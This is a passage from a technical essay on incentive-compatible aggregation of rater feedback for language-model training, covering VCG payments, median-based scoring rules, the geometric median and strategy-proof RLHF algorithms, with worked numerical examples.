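The VCG rule also gives another argument for why choosing the highest total fails without payments. In many settings, if two payment schemes both make honesty best on average under the same rule, a rater's expected payments under them can differ only by a constant. If honesty were best without payments, her expected VCG charge would therefore be the same whatever her utilities were. But a rater who hardly cares which response wins pays almost nothing, while one with strong preferences sometimes pays a lot. Ehlers and colleagues sketch a proof like this and note that completing it would take some more work.

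### What the payments assume

The rule treats a rater's satisfaction as the value of the response to her minus what she pays, both in dollars. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen observe that this shared unit makes it natural to add the raters' values. But the sum then measures what raters would pay, and a richer rater may offer more for the same improvement and so count for more.

Raters also have to report dollar amounts, not ratings on a scale with fixed ends. Suppose the difference between the best and worst response is worth 1 dollar to one rater and 100 dollars to another. If both have to rate those responses 10 and 0, the charges no longer match what the raters gain or lose.

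Paid labelers wouldn't necessarily have to hand over money, because the developer could pay each a fixed fee and deduct the charge. A rater's charge never exceeds the gap between her highest and lowest reported values, so on the ten-point scale a fee of 10 dollars always covers it. If the developer used the money she collects to give rater 2 a refund that depended on rater 2's own report, honesty might no longer be best for rater 2.

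Collusion is a more serious weakness. Raters 1 and 3 both prefer A to B. If rater 1 reports 0 for B and rater 3 reports 10 for A, the totals become 22, 10 and 10, and A wins. Neither pays anything, because A would still win if either one were removed. Rater 1 gets 10 instead of 6, and rater 3 gets 3 instead of 0. Rater 2, who previously paid 7 dollars and got her favourite, now gets a response worth 2 to her. The VCG rule stops a rater from gaining by lying alone, but two raters can gain by coordinating their lies, because each lie removes the payment the other rater would owe.

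Payments don't make every other rule truthful too. A theorem that the economist Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 concerns rules that choose among at least three possible outcomes without using chance, when participants may place any values on them. If payments can make such a rule truthful, it must choose the response x with the highest value of

w₁v₁(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x) + c(x),

where vᵢ(x) is rater i's value for x, and the weights w and the bonus c(x) for each response are fixed in advance. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen put it more briefly. Even with money, a weighted sum of utilities is the only objective that a rule can maximise exactly and truthfully.

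A strategy-proof rule can't choose by the sum of utilities without payments, but once payments are allowed it can choose by little else. A developer who wanted to pick the response with the highest median or minimum valuation couldn't make that rule strategy-proof by charging raters unless she knew that some valuations can't occur. A scale from 0 to 10 rules out some valuations, so Roberts' theorem doesn't strictly apply to it.

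### Payment schemes for language models

Several researchers have adapted these payments to RLHF, often, as Kleine Buening and colleagues note, by extending the VCG rule.

Sun and colleagues have in mind groups, such as hospitals or company departments, that share one model and the cost of training it. The total that their rule maximises includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and each group is charged for the loss it causes in the rest of that total. Each group then does best by reporting its rewards and size honestly, no charge is negative, and no group ends up with a value below zero.

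In the penalised version of the three-rater example, rater 1's penalty would be 0.125 if she were honest and 0.231 if she reported 0 for B (author's calculation). The lie improves the model for her by 0.034 but raises her penalty by 0.107.

Sun and colleagues also show that there is little choice about the payments. For training rules like this one, which respond continuously to the reports, truthful payment schemes can differ from one another only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. If the trainer sees each reward with an error of at most ε, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its rewards. When the errors are small, finding a profitable lie therefore takes more effort than it is worth.

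The main practical problem is computation. To find a group's charge, the developer needs to know which model she would have trained without that group, so ten groups require ten extra training runs. One shortcut compares the final model with versions saved during the main run, but this no longer guarantees strict truthfulness. Another stops the extra runs early. Honesty is then still a group's best strategy, but a charge can become negative, so the developer has to pay the group.

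Soumalias and colleagues design an auction called MOSAIC for advertisers who want a chatbot's replies to favour their products. They reject the VCG rule because it requires the best possible model, which nobody can compute for every question. If the model is only approximately the best, an advertiser might gain by lying. MOSAIC instead has a model write a list of candidate replies and picks one at random, with probabilities that depend on the advertisers' reported rewards and the penalty for departing from the original model. The payments make honest reporting each advertiser's best strategy for any list of candidates, however short.

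For a given list, this is equivalent to charging VCG payments and treating the list as if it contained every possible reply (author's calculation). With candidates A, B and C, rater 1 is left with 0.545 after paying under either scheme. MOSAIC's advantage is that the platform can find the exact optimum for a short list.

In 1,250 simulated runs with 50 questions and invented advertisers, 20 candidate replies were enough to come close to the estimated optimum. This took about as much computation as five ordinary replies. The simulated advertisers had no opportunity to lie, so the tests cover only the quality of the replies and the platform's revenue.

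MOSAIC doesn't guarantee that every advertiser gains by taking part. An advertiser may dislike the reply whether she takes part or not, so staying out doesn't guarantee her zero. Soumalias and colleagues guarantee only that an advertiser with no negative reward for any candidate won't lose. They recommend the auction for any setting where it is reasonable to charge people, a condition that fits advertisers much better than labelers.

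*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) models labelers who each report how they would divide 100% between the possible answers and want the combined division to be close to their own. One of its examples combines the reports by taking the lowest share that any labeler gives each answer and rescaling these shares to add up to 100%. All labelers but one prefer 20% for the first of two answers and 80% for the second, and the remaining labeler prefers 60% and 40%. Honest reports produce 33% and 67%. If the remaining labeler instead claims to prefer 87% and 13%, the result is the 60% and 40% she wants.

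Park and colleagues choose the division with the smallest total distance from the labelers' opinions, and charge each labeler for the extra distance she causes the others. Varying the measure of distance gives them a family of ways to combine opinions. They prove that labelers do best by being honest under these charges, but their experiments don't test the charges.

They admit that most RLHF doesn't impose such costs, but suggest that a government agency could tax labelers or a company could reduce their pay. Both would be hard to introduce. A labeler who loses pay whenever she changes the result may reasonably see this as a fine for disagreeing with her colleagues.

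All three schemes assume that people value money and the outcome on one scale, and define honesty as the best choice for a participant acting alone. Their guarantees don't cover raters who agree on reports in advance.

### Large groups and raters with no stake

In a large group, one report has little effect. Suppose the panel has 100 copies of each of the three raters, and the developer adjusts the penalty so that honest reports produce the same model as before. If one copy of rater 1 reports 0 for B, she gains about 0.0004, compared with 0.034 on the panel of three (author's calculation). Even a slight preference for telling the truth would outweigh that gain.

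But exaggerating doesn't hurt a rater either, so a rater without such a preference still has a reason to do it. If all 100 copies of rater 1 lower B to 0, the effect is as large as on the small panel. They don't need to coordinate, because the same lie is best for each of them if the other raters are honest. A large panel therefore protects the sum better against isolated liars than against many raters giving extreme scores.

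If raters have no stake in the outcome, a developer can add up their ratings. She should then avoid VCG payments, because under the VCG rule, raters report what each response is worth to them. A labeler who will never use the model would honestly report 0 for every response, even if she could clearly see that one was better than the others. If the developer charged her for her influence anyway, she could avoid the charge by giving every response the same score.

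## What if raters care about the score a response receives?

When raters care about a response's published score, a strategy-proof rule can use information that rankings don't contain. Suppose three raters give response A ratings of 10, 2 and 3. A website publishes a single score for A, and each rater wants that score to be as close as possible to her own rating. Here a 10 has to mean something like "excellent" to every rater, whereas until now it has meant only "the best of the three responses".

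The mean gives raters who care about the score a reason to misreport. Response A's mean score is 5 if everyone is honest, but rater 3, who thinks A deserves a 3, can bring it down to 4 by reporting 0. Rater 2 also gains by reporting 0, and if both do so the mean falls to 3.33.

The median gives raters no reason to misreport, for the same reason as on the left-right line. It is 3, which is what rater 3 wants. Rater 1 wants a higher score, but misreporting can only lower it, and rater 2 wants a lower score but can only raise it. A group can't gain either, because to bring the median below 3, someone who rates A at 3 or more has to report a lower number, which moves the score away from her own rating. Median scoring therefore resists the kind of collusion that defeats VCG payments.

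### Moulin's theorem

Scores lie on a line, like the responses that differed only in caution, and each rater's preferences over scores are single-peaked. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that ask each person only for her favourite point on such a line. He found that a rule that treats n raters alike is strategy-proof exactly when it has the form

score = median(r₁, …, rₙ, α₀, …, αₙ),

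where the r's are the ratings and the α's are n + 1 numbers that the designer fixes in advance. The literature calls these extra values phantom voters. As *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains, n − 1 of them are enough if the rule must never choose a score when another would suit some rater better and none worse.

With three raters, there are two extra values. If they are 0 and 10, they cancel out and the rule is the ordinary median. If both are 0, the score is the lowest rating, and if both are 10, it is the highest. If they are 3.33 and 6.67, the five numbers for A are 2, 3, 3.33, 6.67 and 10, so the score is 3.33. No rater can gain by misreporting, because the extra values act like ratings that never change.

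The argument that no other rules qualify starts with a rater whose rating is below the published score. Under a strategy-proof rule, she could report 0 without changing that score. If the score fell, a rater with her original rating who strongly disliked scores that were too high would gain by reporting 0. If it rose, a rater who thought A deserved a 0 would gain by reporting the original rating instead. By the same reasoning, raters above the score could all report 10 without changing it.

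So a score that matches nobody's rating depends only on how many raters gave a higher rating. With three raters, it must be one of the four α's, which are the scores the rule gives when none, one, two or all three report 10 and the rest report 0. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to derive Moulin's formula and several equivalent ones.

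The argument works only if raters may mind a score that is too high more than one that is too low, or the reverse. *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that more rules are strategy-proof if every rater cares only about how far the score is from the one she thinks is right. The additional rules are medians with jumps. One example is the median rounded to a whole number (author's calculation). Suppose the median rater thinks A deserves 4.3. If she cares only about distance, she is content with 4 because it is closer than 5. If she minds a score that is too low more than one that is too high, she may report 4.6 to get a 5.

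### A strategy-proof substitute for the mean

The rule with extra values at 3.33 and 6.67 is an example of the linear median, which spaces the extra values evenly along the scale. The published score is the highest y for which at least y/10 of the raters gave y or more. A's published score is 3.33, because one rater in three gave at least that much and no higher score meets the condition.

Jennings and colleagues prove that this is the only strategy-proof rule that agrees with the mean whenever every rater gives either 0 or 10. The ordinary median does badly in such cases:

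| Ratings | Mean | Median | Linear median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 3 | 5 | 3 | 3.33 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 3.33 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 6.67 | 10 | 6.67 |

Between the last two rows, one rater changes sides, and the median goes from one end of the scale to the other.

The mean minimises the total squared distance from the ratings, and the median minimises the total distance. For A, the total squared distance is 38 at the mean, 46.3 at the linear median and 50 at the median. According to Jennings and colleagues, if ratings are independent and spread uniformly over the scale, the linear median has the lowest expected total squared distance of any strategy-proof rule that treats raters alike and can publish every score. It also has the lowest worst-case total.

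The linear median is also the score that the mean would produce if every rater were strategic (author's calculation). Suppose the website publishes the mean and raters adjust their reports until none of them can gain by another change. Everyone who wants a higher score than the published one then reports 10, and everyone who wants a lower one reports 0. For A, the reports are 10, 0 and 0, and their mean is 3.33. Replacing the mean with the linear median therefore does not change the score if raters were already exaggerating skilfully, and it spares them the guesswork. If they were honest, it lowers A's score from 5 to 3.33 for no benefit.

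### Balinski and Laraki's case for the median

Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, ask how a jury, such as a panel of wine tasters or figure-skating judges, should combine its members' grades. They require a rule to treat all judges alike and all competitors alike, and to respond continuously to the grades. A competitor's final grade must depend only on the grades she receives. If all judges give her the same grade, that grade must be the result, and if all of them raise their grades, the result must rise.

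The only strategy-proof rules that meet these requirements are the order functions, each of which always publishes the grade at one fixed rank, such as the highest or the second highest. The linear median fails the last requirement. If the ratings of A change from 9, 2 and 3 to 10, 2.5 and 3.2, every rater has raised her rating, but the linear median is still 3.33. The requirement is natural, but it has a serious drawback when the panel is divided. Jennings (2010) drops it in the thesis *Monotonicity and Manipulability of Ordinal and Cardinal Social Choice Functions*, partly so that strategy-proof rules can cope better with polarised voters.

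Balinski and Laraki also count how many judges could raise the final grade and how many could lower it. With n judges, the two counts can add up to 2n under the mean, because every judge may be able to do both. Under an order function, such as the median, they add up to at most n + 1. With the median of A's three ratings, raters 2 and 3 could raise the score and raters 1 and 3 could lower it, so the counts add up to four. Raters 1 and 2 could only move the score away from their own ratings.

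Balinski and Laraki choose among the order functions using an argument that the statistician Francis Galton made in 1907. If the published grade is anything but the middle one, a majority of the judges will consider it too high or too low. Balinski and Laraki's voting method, majority judgment, ranks candidates by their middle grade, or by the lower of the two middle grades when the number of judges is even. It breaks a tie by removing one copy of the shared grade from each tied candidate's list and comparing the middle grades again.

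They tested the method at a wine competition near Bordeaux in 2006. Sixty judges, mostly in juries of five, tasted 1,247 wines and described each with one of five words from "Excellent" to "Mediocre". A preliminary evaluation was favourable, but 97% of the grades fell on three of the five levels. They were testing how well the grades separated the wines, not whether the judges graded honestly.

Laslier (2018), in *The strange “Majority Judgment”*, objects that picking the best median means deciding which half of the voters to neglect. Suppose five raters give response X scores of 6, 6, 6, 0 and 0, and response Y scores of 10, 10, 5, 5 and 5. X wins with a median of 6 to Y's 5, although Y's total is 35 and X's is 18, because three raters gave X at least a 6 and no three gave Y more than a 5. The two raters who gave X a 0, perhaps because they found it dangerous, have no effect on the result.

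Balinski replies in *Réponse à des Critiques du Jugement Majoritaire* that this is "a very strange description" of the method and its supposed paradoxes. Galton's argument answers part of the objection, since three of the five raters would consider any score below 6 too low for X. That supports 6 as X's published score, but it doesn't show that X is a better response than Y.

### Two senses of "ordinal"

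The median is ordinal, in the sense that it ignores the distances between ratings. Suppose the website stretches its scale by replacing every score r with r²/10. A's ratings become 10, 0.4 and 0.9. The new median is 0.9, which is what the old median of 3 turns into. The mean doesn't have this property, because the old mean of 5 turns into 2.5 while the mean of the new ratings is 3.77. Balinski and Laraki prove that, among rules that meet their requirements, only order functions have this property for every continuous, increasing change of scale.

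But the median uses the order of ratings across raters, including the fact that rater 3 rates A higher than rater 2 does. No single rater's ranking contains that information. If rater 3 raises A from 3 to 8 and leaves B at 0 and C at 10, her ranking is still C, A, B, but A's median rises from 3 to 8. The median is therefore not ordinal in the sense defined at the start.

The median doesn't need equal steps between grades, but it does need raters to share a scale. Balinski and Laraki show that if each rater's scale could be stretched separately, no rule that meets their requirements would always keep two competitors in the same order. They describe their theory as neither cardinal nor ordinal. Grades can't be meaningfully added in it, but the words on the scale matter, and two scales with the same number of words can lead to different results.

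Converting each rater's scores to a ranking discards how high or low the scores are, which the median uses. A would rank first for one rater and second for two whether all three responses were excellent or all three were useless. Adding a bad fourth response would also raise A's Borda count, whereas A's median depends only on A's ratings.

The first step in the argument for conversion, that strategy-proof rules can use only rankings, is therefore false when raters care about scores. This doesn't contradict the short proof, which assumes that raters care only about which response wins. Here the outcomes are scores, and a rater's rating identifies her favourite score. The median depends on that favourite but not on how much she minds other scores, so a rater who would strongly object to A getting a 5 has no more influence than one who would barely mind.

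### Raters with other aims

A rater who instead wants one response to beat another can still gain by grading dishonestly under the median, as rater 1 did earlier by marking B down so that A would win. Balinski and Laraki prove that no rule that meets their requirements prevents this, but order functions limit it. A rater who thinks the jury has put two responses in the wrong order may be able to lower one's final score or raise the other's, but never both. Rater 1, for example, can lower B's median but can't raise A's.

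Another rater may want the response to receive the highest possible score, for instance because her company built the model that wrote it. Suppose rater 2 wants this and reports 10 for A instead of 2. The mean rises from 5 to 7.67 and the linear median from 3.33 to 6.67, but the ordinary median rises from 3 to 10 (author's calculation). On a small and divided panel, the median can therefore give a dishonest rater more influence than the mean does. Balinski and Laraki's count does not reflect this because it covers only how many judges can move the score, not how far they can move it. With hundreds of raters and many ratings near the middle, a single false report hardly moves the median.

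Balinski and Laraki consider it reasonable to assume that most judges who give grades want the final grade to be close to their own. They don't claim to know what judges want, and they mention some who value honesty for its own sake, some who like to differ from their colleagues, and one who tried to manipulate the pairs figure skating at the 2002 Olympics. Their assumption is plausible when a developer asks a rater how good a single response is, but less so when the rater sees two responses side by side and knows that the scores will decide between them.

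### Scores for several qualities

A website may publish separate scores for accuracy and tone. If it publishes the median of the raters' scores for each, a rater who wants each published score to be close to her own has no reason to misreport either. Jennings and colleagues prove that when raters may weigh the qualities in any way, a strategy-proof rule has to score each quality separately, using a strategy-proof rule for each.

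This protection disappears if the website averages the two medians into an overall score that raters care about (author's calculation). Suppose the raters' scores for accuracy and tone are (8, 2), (2, 2) and (2, 9). Both medians are 2, so the overall score is 2. The first rater thinks the response deserves (8 + 2)/2 = 5 overall. She can't raise the median for accuracy, but if she reports 8 for tone instead of 2, the median for tone becomes 8 and the overall score becomes 5.

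Taking the median of each part separately can also produce a combination that makes no sense. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three people dividing a budget among three uses, where each person puts everything into a different one. Their proposals are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median for each use is 0, so none of the uses gets any money. The same would happen if three raters divided 100% of the weight among accuracy, tone and brevity in this way.

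### The geometric median

The geometric median avoids this. It is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance from all the reports, and for the three budgets it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). In effect, each rater pulls the result toward her own report with the same force, however far away that report is, and the result settles where the pulls cancel out. When raters score only one quality, this is the ordinary median. If reports have no upper or lower limit, one rater can move the mean anywhere, but no minority of raters can do that to the geometric median.

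The geometric median isn't strategy-proof, though. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with three raters, worked through here with specific numbers (author's calculation). One rater reports (0, 0), and another is so far to the right that she always pulls the result directly right. The third wants (0, 4). The result lies where the three equal pulls cancel out, which happens only when they are 120 degrees apart. If the third rater reports honestly, the result is (1.15, 2), which is 2.31 from her ideal. If she reports (0, 6), the result is (1.73, 3), which is 2 from her ideal, so honesty leaves her about 1.15 times as far away as lying does.

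The lie works because it changes the direction in which her report pulls the geometric median. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) notes that a report can move directly away from the geometric median without changing the median.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues then ask how much a rater can gain by lying. They call a rule α-strategy-proof if an honest report never leaves a rater more than 1 + α times as far from her ideal as her best lie would. They first prove that the geometric median doesn't satisfy this for any α, so the ratio can be arbitrarily large. But it becomes very large only when the other raters' opinions lie almost on a line and the rater's ideal is in a very precise place.

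The second theorem is more encouraging. It assumes a large number of raters whose reports are independent draws from a smooth distribution, and at least five qualities. With high probability, the geometric median is then α-strategy-proof for a value of α that depends on how lopsided opinion is. As a point moves away from the geometric median, its average distance from the reports rises, and the curve can be steeper in some directions than in others. If Λ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, then

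α = (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove this formula for two dimensions and give only upper and lower limits for more, but Kantorovich's inequality extends it to any number of dimensions (author's calculation). If opinion is equally spread in all directions, Λ is 1 and a rater gains essentially nothing by lying. If Λ is 4, an honest rater ends up at most about 1.25 times as far from her ideal as she would with her best lie, and if Λ is 100, at most about 5 times as far.

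Λ is large when raters' opinions vary mostly along one line, as when they disagree sharply about caution and hardly at all about tone. A strategic rater does best by moving her report closer to the line along which the others disagree. If many raters do this, the reports vary even less in other directions, and the incentive to lie grows. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that raters could end up ignoring every quality except the most divisive one. The limit on gains is even weaker for a rater who cares most about that quality.

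They propose weakening the pulls along the divisive direction. For raters who weigh the qualities in a given way, the right adjustment makes the geometric median strategy-proof in the limit of many raters. Nobody has a general method for finding that adjustment, and the researchers leave open whether it always exists.

They also ran a simulation with 500,000 random opinions about two qualities and a bloc of 5,000 strategic voters who shared the same ideal. The bloc gained more as the opinions became more stretched. This fits the theory, but the theorem itself covers only a single liar and at least five qualities.

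A developer who worries more about misreporting than about odd combinations should prefer separate medians, which are exactly strategy-proof against a single rater. However, they don't resist coordinated misreporting by groups as the ordinary median does, because raters can each accept a worse result on one quality in exchange for a better one on another.

### Tournesol

One of El-Mhamdi's co-authors, Lê-Nguyên Hoang, works on Tournesol, a platform whose users judge YouTube videos to influence which ones get recommended, so they have an obvious stake in the scores. *Tournesol* (2021), the project's founding paper, has contributors judge videos on several criteria and leaves open how to combine these into one score. It gives the example that a reasonably reliable video is vastly better than a misleading one but not vastly worse than an extremely reliable one. Equal steps on such a scale don't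 represent equal improvements, which is a reason to distrust averages.

Since September 2023, Tournesol has computed its scores with a pipeline of six modules. *Solidago* (2022), the paper on the pipeline, reports more than 10,000 active users, 35,000 videos and 190,000 comparisons. In simulations, it measures how closely the final scores match the true ones as the share of trustworthy users changes. Several active users welcomed the new scores, but the developers did not collect feedback systematically, so the deployment provides little evidence about whether users report honestly.

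Tournesol's users compare videos instead of grading them. A comparison shows which video a user prefers and perhaps by how much, but not whether she thinks either is good. A platform that collects only comparisons has to construct a shared scale before it can take a median, and its scores can be no more meaningful than that scale.

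## What happens when the people who train a model report strategically?

In RLHF, labelers usually rank responses by comparing them instead of giving each one a rating. They can still gain by misreporting, because the training algorithm turns their comparisons into numbers and pools the numbers across labelers.

### From comparisons to a trained model

In its usual form, RLHF works as follows:

1. The developer shows a labeler a prompt and two responses, and she picks the one she prefers.
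2. An algorithm fits the Bradley-Terry model to everyone's choices. This model gives each response a hidden score r and assumes that a labeler picks A over B with probability e^r(A)/(e^r(A) + e^r(B)). The algorithm looks for the scores that make the actual choices most likely.
3. A neural network called the reward model learns to compute these scores from the text, so it can also score responses that no labeler has seen.
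4. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

A popular variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly to fit the comparisons.

In each comparison, a labeler says only which response is better, but many comparisons together can reveal how strongly she prefers it. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that labelers choose partly at random, so that a response wins 73% of the time if its score is higher by 1 and 88% of the time if its score is higher by 2. Two labelers with the same ranking can therefore lead the algorithm to different scores, so the scoring rule isn't ordinal. A labeler can also exaggerate her preference for A over B by picking A every time, when she would honestly pick it in 60% of similar cases.

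Suppose instead that every labeler always picks the response she ranks higher. The result then depends only on rankings, but this doesn't make the rule strategy-proof. Let the three raters of the running example compare every pair equally often, let the starting model give all responses equal probabilities, and set the penalty b to 0.25. Rater 2, who ranks the responses B, A, C, can lie by picking C over A (author's calculation):

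| | Comparisons won by A, B, C | Fitted scores | Trained model | Rater 2's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 67%, 50%, 33% | 0.47, 0, −0.47 | 85%, 13%, 2% | 3.0 |
| Rater 2 picks C over A | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 4.0 |

### Why pooled comparisons reproduce the Borda count

Rater 2 told the same lie against the Borda count, and it works here for the same reason. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda counts. They define a response's Borda count as its average probability of winning a comparison, which ranks responses the same way as the usual points.

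A short argument shows why (author's calculation). At the best fit, the scores predict each response's total wins correctly, since otherwise raising or lowering its score would fit the data better. Write s(t) for 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the predicted chance of winning with a lead of t, and add up the shares of comparisons that response x wins against each rival. With three responses,

(wins of x) + 1/2 = s(r(x) − r(A)) + s(r(x) − r(B)) + s(r(x) − r(C)).

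The 1/2 stands for an imaginary comparison of x with itself. Including it makes the right-hand side the same function of r(x) for every response. This function increases with r(x), so the response with more wins gets the higher score.

The theorem assumes that the developer draws pairs uniformly at random, has unlimited comparisons and can give each response any score. It also assumes a small penalty for large scores, because without it a response that won every comparison would have no best finite score. Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the result on artificial data in which two equally common types of labeler disagreed about some alternatives. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average utility.

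Real training meets these conditions only roughly. For example, developers often draw pairs from the current model's own output, so responses it rarely writes seldom appear in them. The fitted order may then differ from the Borda order, but that doesn't make labelers honest. If the developer keeps the highest-scoring response, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to any way of fitting scores to rankings.

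Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score, so the developer can see where labelers disagree. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which some labelers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of their method, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined.

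This method can reveal disagreement, but it can't tell a labeler who lies from one who sincerely disagrees. When the researchers scored each response by the low end of its score distribution, the reward model preferred the harmful response on 13% of "jailbreak" prompts, down from 25% with ordinary scores. With strategic labelers, this cautious scoring could backfire, because a small group could give a response a low score by always voting against it.

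### Lying about features

Kleine Buening and colleagues study training methods that keep each labeler's data separate. They describe each response by a list of features, such as detail and caution. Each labeler has a weight for every feature, positive if she likes it and negative if she dislikes it. Her reward for a response is the sum of its features, each multiplied by her weight for it. The developer knows the features, estimates the weights from the labelers' comparisons, and wants the policy with the highest total reward across labelers, which the researchers call social welfare.

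A strategic labeler picks false weights and answers every comparison as if they were her own. She can't choose which pairs she sees.

Suppose response X has 0.5 units of detail and 0.5 of caution, while Y has 0.75 of detail and no caution. Labeler 1 cares only about detail and labeler 2 only about caution, each with a weight of 1. The total reward is 1 for X and 0.75 for Y. Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method by Huiying Zhong and colleagues, maximises the total reward while allowing for errors in the estimates. With plenty of data, it picks X, which gives labeler 1 a reward of 0.5.

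Labeler 1 can raise her true reward to 0.75 by pretending to dislike caution as much as she likes detail. X then appears to be worth 0 to her, so its reported total is only 0.5, and Y wins with a total of 0.75.

The same lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues that maximises the reward of the worst-off labeler. Suppose labeler 2 now gives both features a weight of 0.5. If both labelers answer honestly, the method chooses X, because X gives each of them a reward of 0.5 while Y gives labeler 2 only 0.375. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike caution, X appears to give her a reward of zero, so the method chooses Y instead.

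In these examples, labeler 2 loses at most 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one labeler destroys almost all of the welfare. With concrete numbers, it looks like this:

| | Accuracy | Humour | Emoji | True total reward | Total if labeler 1 lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Response Y | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.01 | 0.99995 |

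Suppose labeler 1 cares only about humour, 100 other labelers care only about accuracy, and nobody cares about emoji. If labeler 1 claims to care only about emoji, Y narrowly wins. Her reward rises by 0.01, but the total reward falls by 99%.

This case depends on the scale of the weights. Each of the other labelers gives accuracy a weight of 0.01, so all 100 together count as much as the weight of 1 that labeler 1 claims for emoji. If the developer scaled every labeler's weights to the same length, the others would easily outvote her. But scaling wouldn't stop the lie about caution in the example with Pessimistic Social Welfare, where Y would still win by 0.53 to 0.50 (author's calculation).

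### How much welfare can strategy-proof training achieve?

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that, with k labelers, no strategy-proof RLHF method can guarantee more than 1/k of the highest possible welfare.

The proof turns an election into a training problem by making each candidate a response with its own feature, so labelers can value the responses in any way. Every labeler values her favourite at 1, her second choice at almost 1 and the rest at almost 0. A strategy-proof training method then gives a strategy-proof voting rule.

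If the method picks one response for certain, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that some labeler is a dictator. Suppose the dictator ranks X first and Y second, while everyone else ranks Y first and X last. The method has to pick X, whose total is about 1, even though Y's is about k. A method that can only ever choose from one or two of the responses would do even worse in some cases.

The preprint's proof for policies that pick at random has a gap, because it treats all the unilateral rules in Gibbard's theorem on rules that use chance, which depend on one labeler's ranking, as dictatorships. In the proof's example, k labelers have different favourites and the same second choice, as in Dutta and colleagues' election, so dictatorships never pick that shared response. A rule that draws a labeler at random and tosses a coin between her top two responses picks the shared one half the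 time, so it achieves more than half of the best possible total.

For rules that use only rankings, a different example closes the gap (author's calculation). Suppose each of the k labelers ranks the shared response in place t and values her top t responses at almost 1. Their top t lists have only the shared response in common. A strategy-proof rule that treats all responses alike can't favour a labeler's t-th choice over the ones above it, so it picks the shared response at most 1/t of the time. Every other response has a total of about 1 or less. The rule achieves at most about 1/k + 1/t of the best total, which approaches 1/k as t grows.

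This repair doesn't cover random rules that use strength of preference, because Gibbard's theorem is about rankings. The omission matters because these training methods estimate how strongly each labeler likes each feature.

A random dictatorship with equal weights picks one of the k labelers at random and uses her favourite response. If no reward is negative, this achieves on average at least 1/k of the highest possible total reward, because each labeler values her favourite at least as much as the response with the highest total.

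The bounds in the earlier section on lost utility depend on the number of responses and hold for any number of raters, while the 1/k bound depends on the number of labelers and allows any number of responses. With 100 labelers and only three responses, a strategy-proof method that never uses chance can't guarantee more than about 1% of the best total, but the lottery that combines a random dictatorship with Feige and Tennenholtz's quadratic rule guarantees 66%, provided that every labeler's utilities run from 0 to 1. With three labelers and 1,000 responses, a random dictatorship still guarantees a third. So the 1/k bound is most informative when there are few labelers and many possible responses, which fairly describes a small panel and a language model that can write almost anything.

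### A median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues then look for a situation in which a method can do much better than 1/k. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps ("MLE" stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make a labeler's choices most likely):

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from her own comparisons.
2. Put a confidence set around each estimate, a region that very probably contains the weights she is reporting.
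3. Choose one point from each labeler's set and take the median weight for each feature. Score every policy by its expected reward under the medians that are worst for it.
4. Train the policy with the highest worst-case reward.

The median resists manipulation for the reason given in the section on published scores, but here the outcome is a policy, so the algorithm also needs the set of average features that policies can attain to be a box. For example, if detail and caution can each average anywhere from −1 to 1, then every combination of the two averages must be attainable.

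Under this assumption, the developer can decide about each feature separately. The best policy is as cautious as possible if the median weight on caution is positive, and as incautious as possible if it is negative. Training therefore amounts to a majority vote on each feature, which is strategy-proof. A labeler who likes caution gains nothing by exaggerating how much, because only the sign of the weight matters.

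The protection fails when the attainable averages don't form a box. Suppose responses A, B and C each have their own feature, so that a labeler's weights are her ratings. Making A more likely then makes B or C less likely, so the attainable averages form a triangle. With exact estimates, the algorithm picks the response with the highest median rating, and rater 1 can again make A win by marking B down to 2.

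Real features may not fill a box either, since a very detailed answer can hardly be very short. Linear weights also can't represent a labeler who prefers answers of medium length. A developer could add a feature for this preference, but it would depend on length, so the two features wouldn't fill a box.

### What the algorithm guarantees

With exact knowledge of the reported weights, the algorithm is strategy-proof under the box assumption. With n comparisons per labeler and d features, a labeler can gain at most a constant times

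κ·√((d + log(k/δ))/n)

by misreporting, with probability at least 1 − δ. Four times as many comparisons cut this bound roughly in half. The number κ is small if her comparisons tell the developer enough about every policy that training might produce. She can't influence it, because it depends on the pairs she sees and not on her answers.

Some incentive to lie remains because the estimates contain errors. If a labeler likes caution only slightly, her confidence set may include negative weights, and the algorithm may treat her as someone who dislikes caution. She can move the whole set above zero by exaggerating her preference. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that such exaggeration does not weaken the welfare guarantee.

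That guarantee limits how far the policy's average reward per labeler can fall short of the best possible. Leaving out constants, the shortfall is at most

√(d·log(k/δ)/k) + k·√((d + log(k/δ))/n)·c,

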